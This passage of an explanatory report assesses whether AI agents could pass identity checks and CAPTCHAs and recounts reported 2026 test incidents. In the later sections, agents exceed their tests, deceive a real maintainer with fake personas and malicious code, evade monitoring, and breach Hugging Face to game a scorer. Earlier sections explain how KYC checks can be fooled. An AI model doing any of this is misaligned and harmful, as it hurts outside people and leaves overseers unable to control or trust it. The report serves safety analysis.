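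The greater concern about a slow network is how hard it would be to remove. None of the published results from these whole-chain tests measures how long copies survive when someone tries to delete them. RepliBench suggests that the models of 2025 were poor at keeping their access, but a copy on a neglected device may not need much skill. Most owners of hijacked television boxes don't know anything is wrong, and Schneier points out that many such devices can't receive security updates, so the only way to fix them is to replace them.

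## Identity verification by document and face

An agent that rents computers instead of hijacking them has to pay for them, so it may have to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Every model failed the RepliBench task of April 2025, the only public test in which AI agents attempted such a check from start to finish. Some commercial checks have since turned out to accept forged documents fairly often. But most of that evidence comes from forgeries that people made or submitted, not from agents completing the process alone.

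### AISI's test of a complete check

The agent had to invent a person and produce a selfie and a photograph of a matching identity card that a know-your-customer (KYC) system would accept. The AI Security Institute calls this system simple. The published description includes no live video, database search or human reviewer, which a bank might add.

Models often produced cards that were far too plain to look real. Some used image generators instead, but they also failed. AISI expected later models to score substantially higher on this task because better image generators had come out since it ran the test. Better images would not help an agent with other parts of a real check, such as turning its head on request or providing a credit history for an invented person.

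The failures also don't prove that success was impossible. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 31%.

No later score for the task appears to be public. In April 2026, the newest model listed on a website that tracks results on the AI Security Institute's benchmark was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the site lists only overall scores. Developers may have run similar tests without publishing the results.

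Two models reached an average success rate of over 60% by summer 2025, but AISI gives no separate scores for the 11 evaluations behind that average, so it doesn't show whether either model can complete the KYC task. Even if the KYC task is one of the 11, a model could fail it every time and still average up to 91% by always succeeding at the other ten.

Nobody outside the companies and institutes that run such tests can say how a current agent would score. It would very probably make better images than early 2025 models did. How much better images would help it pass a real check depends on what else the check examines.

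### How a remote check reaches its verdict

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the core of a remote check as two functions. Face verification, FV, compares two images and returns "verified" if they show the same face. Liveness detection, LD, takes a video and returns "detected" if a live person appears in it. The system accepts the applicant as the document's rightful owner if:

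FV(document photo, applicant's face) = verified, and LD(video) = detected

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because both functions work only on images the applicant sends. The paper analyses an impostor who holds a victim's document and appears on camera as a live deepfake, a synthetic imitation of the victim's face. If the deepfake resembles the document's photo and makes every required movement, it satisfies both functions. Neither function tests whether the document is genuine, so that needs a separate check.

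A forger also has to get the false images into the system. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In a presentation attack, someone holds a forged document in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, someone feeds false images into the system digitally, without a camera capturing them. Researchers use the same distinction for faces.

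The distinction between presentation and injection attacks matters more for agents than for human fraudsters, because an agent can't physically hold up a card or show its face to a camera. It would need either a human helper or an injection attack. Laboratory tests of presentation attacks measure how often a check fails against a person with a good forgery, but they provide little direct evidence about software working alone.

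*Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the research, similarly finds that systems that examine people in person, such as those at a border, are difficult to fool with deepfakes, but it cites evidence that sophisticated deepfakes can fool online systems, including authentication on mobile phones. An agent would apply online, where the check has less information to work with.

### The US government's tests

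Independent error rates for commercial systems come mainly from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The first phase compared selfies with identity documents, the second examined the documents, and the third tested liveness checks against presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. The testing ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) by Microblink, a company that sells document checks.

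DHS set a minimum standard, called a threshold, and a stricter goal for each measure. It measured both how often systems accepted attackers and how often they turned away genuine customers. It also tested active liveness checks, which require the user to do something, such as move their head, and passive ones, which analyse the images without requiring any action.

| Check | Systems tested | Met every threshold | Attacks or impostors accepted, where known |
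|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 16 | 10 | Below 0.01% for two systems (vendors' figures) |
| Document | 7 | 1 | Just under 5.7%, over 10% and 13.8% for three systems |
| Active liveness | 6 | 1 | 0% and 3.3% for two systems |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 1.7% for the one system that met every threshold |

The published accounts don't describe any of the forgeries or attacks as AI-made, so the rates measure how well the systems resist deception in general. AI-generated material could fool them more or less often. The systems were much weaker at checking documents and liveness than at comparing faces.

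### Documents

A DHS laboratory supplied the forged documents. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one of the seven systems accepted over 10% of the forgeries and rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document.

Another system made the opposite tradeoff, rejecting only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepting 13.8% of the forgeries. A business might well prefer it to a stricter system, since turning away real customers costs money.

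Five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet DHS's threshold. Microblink says nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Accounts of the sample differ, with Microblink mentioning more than 2,000 documents from 24 states and Biometric Update mentioning documents from Maryland and California. The best system met the threshold for genuine documents and the stricter goal for forgeries, so a good automatic check is possible. But a forger can often choose among many services, so whether the forger eventually gets an account depends more on the weaker systems.

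Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on AI-made identity cards unlike any the models had trained on. Even when set to favour security, the best models accepted more than 25% of the fakes as genuine. Companies may use better models than these public ones. Still, the result fits with the team's review of public datasets from 2019 to 2025, which found that the forgeries in them differed from those in actual use. Good results on such datasets can therefore make a detector look safer than it is.

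*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) argues that people may be overestimating the risk of forgery with image generators. Vinogradov examined the output of several public generators as a document expert would and found that they imitated the general look of a document but not its physical structure. Manufacturers engrave some cards with lasers, print them with several techniques and use inks that glitter under ordinary light. Learning what a card looks like does not teach a generator how light behaves on a particular ink.

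Vinogradov's study is qualitative, and he didn't submit any images to a working verification system. It shows that a trained examiner can still recognise a generated document, at least for the generators he tried, but not how often an automatic check would. Blur, poor lighting and compression in a phone photograph remove some of the fine detail that an expert relies on. The DHS results suggest that many automatic checks miss forgeries anyway, so the checks could be unsafe even if Vinogradov is right about the images.

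Das and colleagues also found that AI generators repeatedly produced faulty lettering when they edited text in non-Latin scripts. A detector could use such errors for as long as generators make them. But in 2025 someone in Bengaluru demonstrated highly realistic AI-made copies of Indian identity cards, so checking the lettering is an unreliable defence even for non-Latin scripts.

Some passports and identity cards have a chip containing data that the issuing authority has signed cryptographically. Software can verify this signature, which even a realistic picture of a document can't supply. However, many remote checks can't read a chip. A genuine chip also proves only that the document is genuine, so the check still has to establish that the applicant is its owner.

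### Matching the face to the document

In the DHS test of face matching, 1,632 volunteers used consumer smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Most systems did well, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some already had trouble finding and cropping the photograph on the card.

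Impostors who were demographically similar to the document's owner were harder to reject. They raised the false match rate 11-fold on the median system, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it acceptably low. Ten systems met all of DHS's thresholds, so at least three of those still had trouble with similar impostors. One vendor, Shufti, says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons with similar impostors, or one in 5,000.

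These rates describe someone using another person's document and are much less informative about an invented person, as in AISI's task. An agent that made both pictures would only need them to show the same face, which needn't be a real person's. Even a perfect matching system would accept the pair. To stop the agent, the document check would have to detect that no authority had issued the card, or the liveness check would have to detect that no such person was at the camera.

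### Liveness

Liveness systems did better than document checks in the DHS tests, but few were both secure and convenient. Only one of the 12 passive systems kept accepted attacks below the threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight met the threshold for letting genuine people through. A company that judged passive systems by how few customers complained could easily choose one with poor security.

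Three of the six active systems kept out enough attacks, and one of them accepted none. Identy.io says it is that system's vendor in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The system also appears to have rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit, based on the matching result in Biometric Update's account. Accepting no attacks in one laboratory does not rule out successful attacks elsewhere, particularly because the test covered presentation attacks and an agent working alone would have to use injection.

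The two liveness tests also differed in design. Identy.io explains that the active test covered the whole process with real users, while the passive test used samples collected beforehand. The gap between active and passive systems could therefore come partly from how they were tested.

Deepfakes that change a face during a live video are the more relevant threat. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested them in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some attacks. The system combined a passive detector with requests for randomly chosen gestures. The gestures can expose errors because the deepfake software has to show the false face in an unusual position or partly covered. Companies already use such requests widely, but often choose the gestures by intuition.

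Some challenges gave little or no benefit against the deepfakes. The attacks took longer than genuine users to satisfy the system, so a slow response could be a useful warning. The study is a proof of concept with few sessions, and faster software could remove the delay. Its results are still evidence against the two-function model's assumption that a deepfake can make any requested movement.

Liveness checks may become less effective over time, because passive detectors that recognise older deepfakes often fail on new ones. A system's measured error rate can therefore go out of date even if the system doesn't change.

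### When several checks work together

A bank normally requires an applicant to pass all of these checks. Suppose a forged card has a 13.8% chance of passing the document check and the accompanying attack has a 3.3% chance of passing the liveness check, as with two of the DHS systems. If the outcomes were independent, both would succeed only about once in 220 attempts, so the combination would be fairly strong even though each check is mediocre.

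The document and face checks are probably not independent. A forger who can make a convincing card is probably also better than average at faking a face. An injection attack could also supply both the document image and the video, so a single weakness in how the system receives images might defeat both checks. An attacker's chance of passing both could then be much closer to the chance of passing one than it would be if the checks were independent.

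At a success rate of one in 220, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 37% chance of yielding at least one account. But a hundred applications create a pattern that isn't visible in any single image, and many services look for such patterns.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. These standards require financial institutions to identify customers with reliable documents, data or information from independent sources. Records that a government or credit agency already holds are independent of the applicant, unlike an uploaded selfie, so a database search can catch a false identity that every image check has accepted.

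Such a search works differently against invented and stolen identities. An invented person has no history, which is suspicious, though some genuine applicants have little history either. A stolen identity has a real history, but an impostor would have to imitate the owner's face. Image generators have made it easier to produce a face, but they can't add an old entry to a government register.

Monitoring continues after the account opens. FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* lists warning signs that national authorities use, such as several customers sharing one device or money leaving an account immediately after it arrives. FATF doesn't report how often these signs catch a false customer. Authorities chose them to find fraud and laundering, so it's unclear how well they would detect an agent that used its account only to pay for computers. Still, an agent would need to keep its account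 for as long as it had bills to pay, and it could lose the account a week after passing the opening check.

### People using AI and agents acting alone

FATF's horizon scan describes several cases in which criminals used deepfakes to get past customer checks. In one country, they opened bank accounts with partly invented identities and defeated facial recognition. These cases are good evidence that real checks sometimes fail, but in all of them people ran the operation and AI supplied some of the material.

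The scan lists money laundering run by AI agents with little human oversight as a potential risk and sketches scenarios, several of which draw on real cases. But FATF doesn't say that an agent has completed a customer check alone. When FATF (2025) announced the scan, it named AI agents among the technologies criminals can exploit, but its example was deepfakes in online fraud.

The role of AI image generators in document fraud is uncertain. Das and colleagues cite an underground service that sold more than 10,000 forged documents, which they describe as AI-generated. Some reportedly passed KYC checks on major platforms, and the service's operator later pleaded guilty. Vinogradov suspects that the documents were made mostly with conventional image editing and that AI had a minor part. If he is right, the case shows that forged documents can pass checks, but it is weak evidence of what image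 generators can do.

Sumsub, which sells identity checks, reports that coordinated attacks with several steps rose by 180% worldwide in 2025 and that "AI fraud agents" are emerging, according to Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*. The 180% figure includes attacks run by people and doesn't show how many succeeded. Sumsub also sells a product to counter this kind of fraud.

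Other widely quoted numbers have a similar limitation. They show that businesses have a problem, but they don't measure the chance that a particular forgery will pass. Das and colleagues cite losses of about $27 billion from identity fraud in the United States in 2024, and a survey in India in which 69% of organisations considered their KYC systems inadequate against AI-made documents. Experian, which sells identity checks, was one of the two companies behind the survey.

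A person using an image generator also does work that these reports don't focus on: throwing away bad images, holding the phone, answering unexpected questions and deciding when to give up. An agent would have to do all of this itself or find someone to do it. The desktop agents in OSWorld 2.0 often failed when a task's requirements changed halfway through, which can easily happen in an identity check, for example if the verifier requests a second document.

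An agent can work without rest and at little cost, and needs no training in document design. Europol, the European Union's police agency, told FATF that ready-made AI tools already let offenders with few skills commit sophisticated crimes. A capable agent could probably operate tools that unskilled people can use, so it could plausibly pass a weak check that relies on still images. The published evidence doesn't show that an agent has done so, and it gives even less reason to think one could pass a check that combines live video with independent records.

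### Credentials that tie an agent to a person

Companies increasingly want to let agents shop, pay and manage accounts for their owners, so they can't block all automated customers. Several organisations are instead trying to link each agent to a person responsible for it.

Sumsub's product tries to detect when software is operating an account, then estimates the risk. For sensitive actions, such as opening an account or making a large payment, it can require a liveness check from the person behind the agent. Sumsub claims this prevents deepfakes from standing in for real users, but Help Net Security's report of the claim includes no independent test results. The DHS tests are a reason for caution, because the link between an agent and a verified person is only as reliable as the liveness check that establishes it. The product also depends on detecting the automation, and an agent using a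 false identity would have good reason to look like an ordinary customer.

McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, names three other organizations that are building ways to verify whom an agent represents and to obtain a person's approval for what it does. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of identifiers for companies, the FIDO Alliance develops standards for signing in without passwords, and iProov sells face checks.

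Digital credentials could remove the need for a picture of the document. A government can issue a digital identity document with a cryptographic signature, and a bank can verify that signature much as it would verify a passport chip. US regulators have clarified that banks may use qualifying government-issued digital credentials to verify customers under existing rules, according to a headline in AMLP Forum's *FATF tightens risk based evaluations*. An agent couldn't produce a valid signature with an image generator, so it would have to steal someone's credential or persuade the credential's owner to help.

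Persuasion may be the harder problem. In AISI's tests, models failed the KYC task but had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. FATF describes launderers who recruit people willing to let others use their accounts. Such a person has a genuine document, face and credential, and would pass every check described here. Tying an agent to that person wouldn't stop the agent from opening an account, but it would give investigators someone to question and the bank an account to close.

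An agent acting for a verified owner might use its permission to spend money on something the owner never intended. A credential would not prevent this, because it only confirms whom the agent represents. Prevention would require a limit on what the agent may do or a request for fresh approval.

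## CAPTCHAs, account sign-up and invented personas

Most online services never verify who their customers are. An email provider, a forum or a site that hosts software usually asks for a working email address and perhaps a solved CAPTCHA, and other users then judge the account by its activity. Agents have had much more success with these checks than with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In a July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents opened accounts on real websites, and one used invented personas to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

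### CAPTCHAs

Early CAPTCHAs required visitors to read distorted text, which was easy for people and used to be hard for software. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and four read the distorted text correctly every time. Newer CAPTCHAs require visitors to drag a missing piece into place, click symbols in a given order or reassemble a scrambled picture. Some also record how the visitor moves and clicks.

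*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 newer types of CAPTCHA. It left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because basic recognition programs can solve them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and even the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, fell far short of that. The model that cost the most to run, at $94.60, solved 5.0%.

CAPTCHA scores from 2026 range from near zero to 90%, depending mainly on the puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) uses puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for agents. GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% of them, and none of the other five models solved more than 3.2%. Four months later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles in *HLL*. Its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had solved 3.0% of the Next-Gen puzzles. One new version can't plausibly account for a gap that large, so most of it must come from the puzzles, and perhaps some from the scaffolds.

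Song and colleagues also made their own puzzles harder in three ways. They surrounded the puzzle with a cluttered and sometimes deceptive web page, made the puzzle itself more difficult, or checked how the agent reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right. The more difficult puzzles cover only five of the ten types, and the checks on how the agent reached its answer cover only eight, so the figures in brackets show how the same model did on the same types without the added difficulty.

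| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% (97.8%) | 23.8% (88.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% (73.7%) | 45.0% (71.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% (79.2%) | 26.3% (65.8%) |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% (47.0%) | 11.3% (51.0%) |

The other four models solved between 9% and 35% on a clean page. Clutter made little difference to the better models, but the process checks more than halved the scores of three of the four models in the table. Claude Opus 4.6's score for restoring scrambled pictures fell from 96.5% to zero when the process counted as well as the answer.

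The process checks are the condition most like a commercial CAPTCHA, since many commercial CAPTCHAs also use behaviour to decide whether a visitor is human. But Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce a complete commercial system, and their main results cover only models, not people. If ordinary people also failed the process checks fairly often, a real website would have to loosen them, which would make them easier for agents too.

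*CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) tested models on 26 types of CAPTCHA found on real websites, including versions of Google's reCAPTCHA and its competitor hCaptcha. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score. GPT-5.4 did about as well as open models of 8 and 32 billion parameters that the researchers trained to solve CAPTCHAs. An agent running on modest hardware would therefore not need a leading model for this step.

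*CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found in October that the agents it evaluated still had most trouble with exact counting, precise geometry and doing things in the right order. Similarly, in *HLL*, clicking symbols in a given order was the hardest task for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded 55.5% of the time. No other model did better than 32.5%.

All these scores come from single attempts, but a website usually offers a new puzzle after a failure. If attempts were independent, an agent that solves 45% of puzzles would solve at least one of four about 91% of the time, and an agent that solves 5.9% would do so about 22% of the time. The cost of each attempt and limits on retries would protect a site further, as *Next-Gen CAPTCHAS* argues, but an agent that needs an email account can look for a provider with an easier puzzle. The models in *HLL* date from spring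 2026 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

### Opening an ordinary account

Solving a CAPTCHA is one part of opening an account. The agent may also have to fill in a form, receive a code and respond when the site rejects something. Few published results measure account sign-up on its own.

*ClawBench* (2026) comes close to measuring account sign-up. It gives agents everyday tasks on live websites, along with an email address for registering accounts and receiving codes, and a fake payment card. An evaluator decides whether the agent completed the whole task, so the score doesn't measure sign-up separately. Where a site requires a phone number, the instructions require only the steps before that point. An agent may therefore pass such a task without obtaining an account.

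Failures on live websites are also hard to interpret because, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, they combine cases where the agent lacked the ability with cases where the site blocked it. This is a flaw in a test meant to compare shopping assistants, but it matters less for assessing loss of control, since blocking a capable agent stops it as effectively as a lack of ability would. The difference becomes important when the agent can go to another site with weaker defences.

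The best evidence of agents signing up for real services comes from AISI's incident in July. GPT-5.6 Sol passed four CAPTCHAs while registering accounts with six providers of internet services, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, opened several accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. RepliBench's sign-up task, by contrast, simulated the email and text-message checks.

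These successes show that agents using mid-2026 models could open accounts on ordinary services without a person's help, but they don't give a success rate because the number of failed attempts is unknown. Neither model had instructions to open the accounts, and both did so to help with something else.

### What happened in July 2026

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, identifies 19 actions on the live internet, across 10 runs, that went beyond what the test allowed.

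| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of Mythos 5's runs included at least one such action, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and some agents built on what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

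Several features of the test made the behaviour possible or more likely:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually does to measure what a model can do.
- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outside targets. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.
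- AISI had general security monitoring, but nothing built to watch the test as it ran.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company's model was running without cyber safeguards and that AISI had intended it to have internet access. The agents did not break out of their test environment, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier that month.

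The faulty prompts only partly explain this behaviour. AISI thinks that tasks which seem nearly impossible push models towards breaking rules, but some agents acted the same way even when they had the information to solve the task as intended.

### The personas and the maintainer

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent was gathering information about its target when it came across a real developer. The developer's email address happened to use an internet domain that the agent had also seen in records inside the cyber range, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent concluded that it could reach the target through the developer's open-source software. Neither the developer nor the software was connected to the test.

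The agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target through software it relies on. It used one of its GitHub accounts to propose a change to a project. The change looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw it and warned the maintainer.

The agent denied wrongdoing. It replaced the malicious part with a different version while publicly claiming to have fixed a mistake, iTnews reports. A second persona then joined the discussion, posing as a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found it helpful.

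Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents. After reading both accounts' replies, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Claude and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

The agent also contacted the maintainer and another developer directly, and attached malicious files to some of its messages. It left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might read its contributions. AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way. As far as AISI could establish, none of these attempts worked or caused harm.

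GPT-5.6 Sol did not get as far. It used its new accounts to build the infrastructure for an attack on the system inside the range, but the attack failed because of a technical mistake in the model's set-up. In the actions reported, it did not try to deceive a person.

### What the agents left for each other

Another Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents working on the same challenge could find them. It later added instructions on how they should coordinate. AISI found that later agents discovered and used the accounts and other material.

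AISI started the runs separately and gave the agents no shared memory, but a public website came to serve as one. Later agents could begin with accounts they had not needed to open themselves. The agents did not need to agree on a plan in advance, because any agent that searched the internet for its target could come across the messages.

Shutting down an agent does not remove the accounts it has left on outside services. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents' accounts stayed on GitHub's servers. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. An escaped agent could leave similar accounts on services that nobody knew to check.

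The agents were not good at staying hidden. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to avoid some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff soon found the malicious request, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days.

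AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and tighter controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It also requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test. These measures would make a repeat less likely at AISI, though they don't protect a maintainer from agents that somebody else runs.

### Did the agent know that the people were real?

It is hard to tell from the record how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people, and AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, leaves the question open. The agent wrote in its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but apparently still concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise.

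AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, AISI stated plainly in the summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). It often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

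The model also sometimes concluded, against the evidence it had been given, that a target was simulated, but it never wrongly concluded that a target was real. AISI describes this as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Mythos 5 did this more often than less capable Anthropic models.

AISI presumably did not let the model attack the real maintainer again in the replays, so a model that suspected a simulation would have been right, whatever it was told in the summary. AISI acknowledges that models may behave differently when they think they are in a test. The replays are therefore weak evidence of what Mythos 5 would do if it were certain that it could hurt someone, but stronger evidence that telling a model the target is real may not be enough to stop it.

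Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of those replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% applies only once an agent has reached that point, and most of Mythos 5's original runs included no unsanctioned action. The other models had the same history and opportunity but usually didn't attack, so the test conditions can't be the whole cause.

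Flawed reasoning of this kind also makes an agent harder to supervise. Companies use other models to check an agent's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the reasoning made the attack look justified. Both statements can be true if the company uses several kinds of monitoring. An outside user with only one of them would have less protection.

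### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI later tested for similar behaviour in simulations, and reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The increase may partly reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness, since an earlier model might try just as often but get less far. To separate the two, we would need to compare how often each model began an attack.

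OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less prone overall to breaking security and safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result. A model could break fewer rules across many kinds of task and still carry out more of these particular attacks, and OpenAI's tests may have used different instructions and safeguards. AISI's narrower result is more relevant to an agent that is trying to get into protected systems, while OpenAI's broader one is probably more relevant to an ordinary customer's assistant, though OpenAI was assessing its own product.

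AISI's October analysis found that other models, including GPT-6 Astra, showed the same gap between what they acknowledged and what they did, so the July behaviour was not limited to one Anthropic model. All of this evidence comes from cyber tests, in which the agent's task already involves breaking into something. It is unclear whether agents doing accounting or customer service would behave the same way.

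The simulation also can't show how often such an attack would succeed in the real world, even if an agent completes every simulated technical step. In July, the last step depended on a person who had reason to be suspicious.

### What a persona can obtain

Demir mistook two accounts for people, although nobody had verified an identity for either. An agent can therefore be mistaken for a person without passing identity verification, at least in a written discussion lasting a few days.

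Demir examined what the code did, so the refusal didn't depend on recognising an AI either. A human fraudster's code would also have failed. A CAPTCHA or a liveness check might have kept the agent out earlier, but once it was inside, the useful question was whether the software was safe to run, which maintainers can ask about every contribution without knowing who sent it.

This defence works only when the request leaves something to inspect and somebody inspects it. Demir was a member of the public who happened to look, and the second persona nearly persuaded him that he was wrong. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A busy maintainer without such a volunteer might have accepted the change. One rejected request is also weak evidence of how often maintainers in general would refuse, and an agent can approach many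 projects.

The agent's accounts were only days old, and it used the second persona to supply the support that a genuine contributor would have earned from others. An agent could instead submit useful changes for months before asking for anything harmful. That would be harder to detect, but the agent would have to keep each persona's history consistent over a very long task. No test described here has measured whether agents can do this.

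An agent trying to escape could use free accounts to store files, leave instructions and contact people. The accounts alone would not pay for a powerful computer, but the agent might use a persona to persuade someone to provide the computer or the money for it. Such a request contains no code to test, so the recipient would have to find out who was asking, which the persona is meant to prevent.

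## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. OpenAI was running the agents in a cyber test and had not told them to attack any company. Agents in AISI's tests also attempted attacks two weeks later, but failed.

Most of the public detail comes from two reports of 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members wrote METR's report with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

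### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag as proof. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version, and some of them were probably impossible. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared server inside OpenAI.

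Agents that were supposed to work separately used this server to leave each other messages. They had started in May, during training, when one agent asked for a missing file. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrative control of the server. A security alert the next day led OpenAI's staff to the activity, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and they set up new message boards that day.

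According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main board between then and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

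### From the attack to its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on them. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

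Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its internal systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and warned the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

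OpenAI therefore took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test. By then, Hugging Face had cut off the attackers and announced the break-in.

### What the agents wanted

The agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the main board. But they concluded from the research paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They set out to fool this scorer, and METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

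METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and interest in solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents trying to steal solutions. METR's explanation seems better supported, because many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither report suggests that they wanted to escape from OpenAI.

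Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An agent couldn't easily discover this, because its run ended when it submitted an answer.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

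### Sustaining the work for days

An agent working alone has to remember what it has done, and its work ends when its budget runs out. The message board eased both problems. The agent that started the main board later passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed work on to others.

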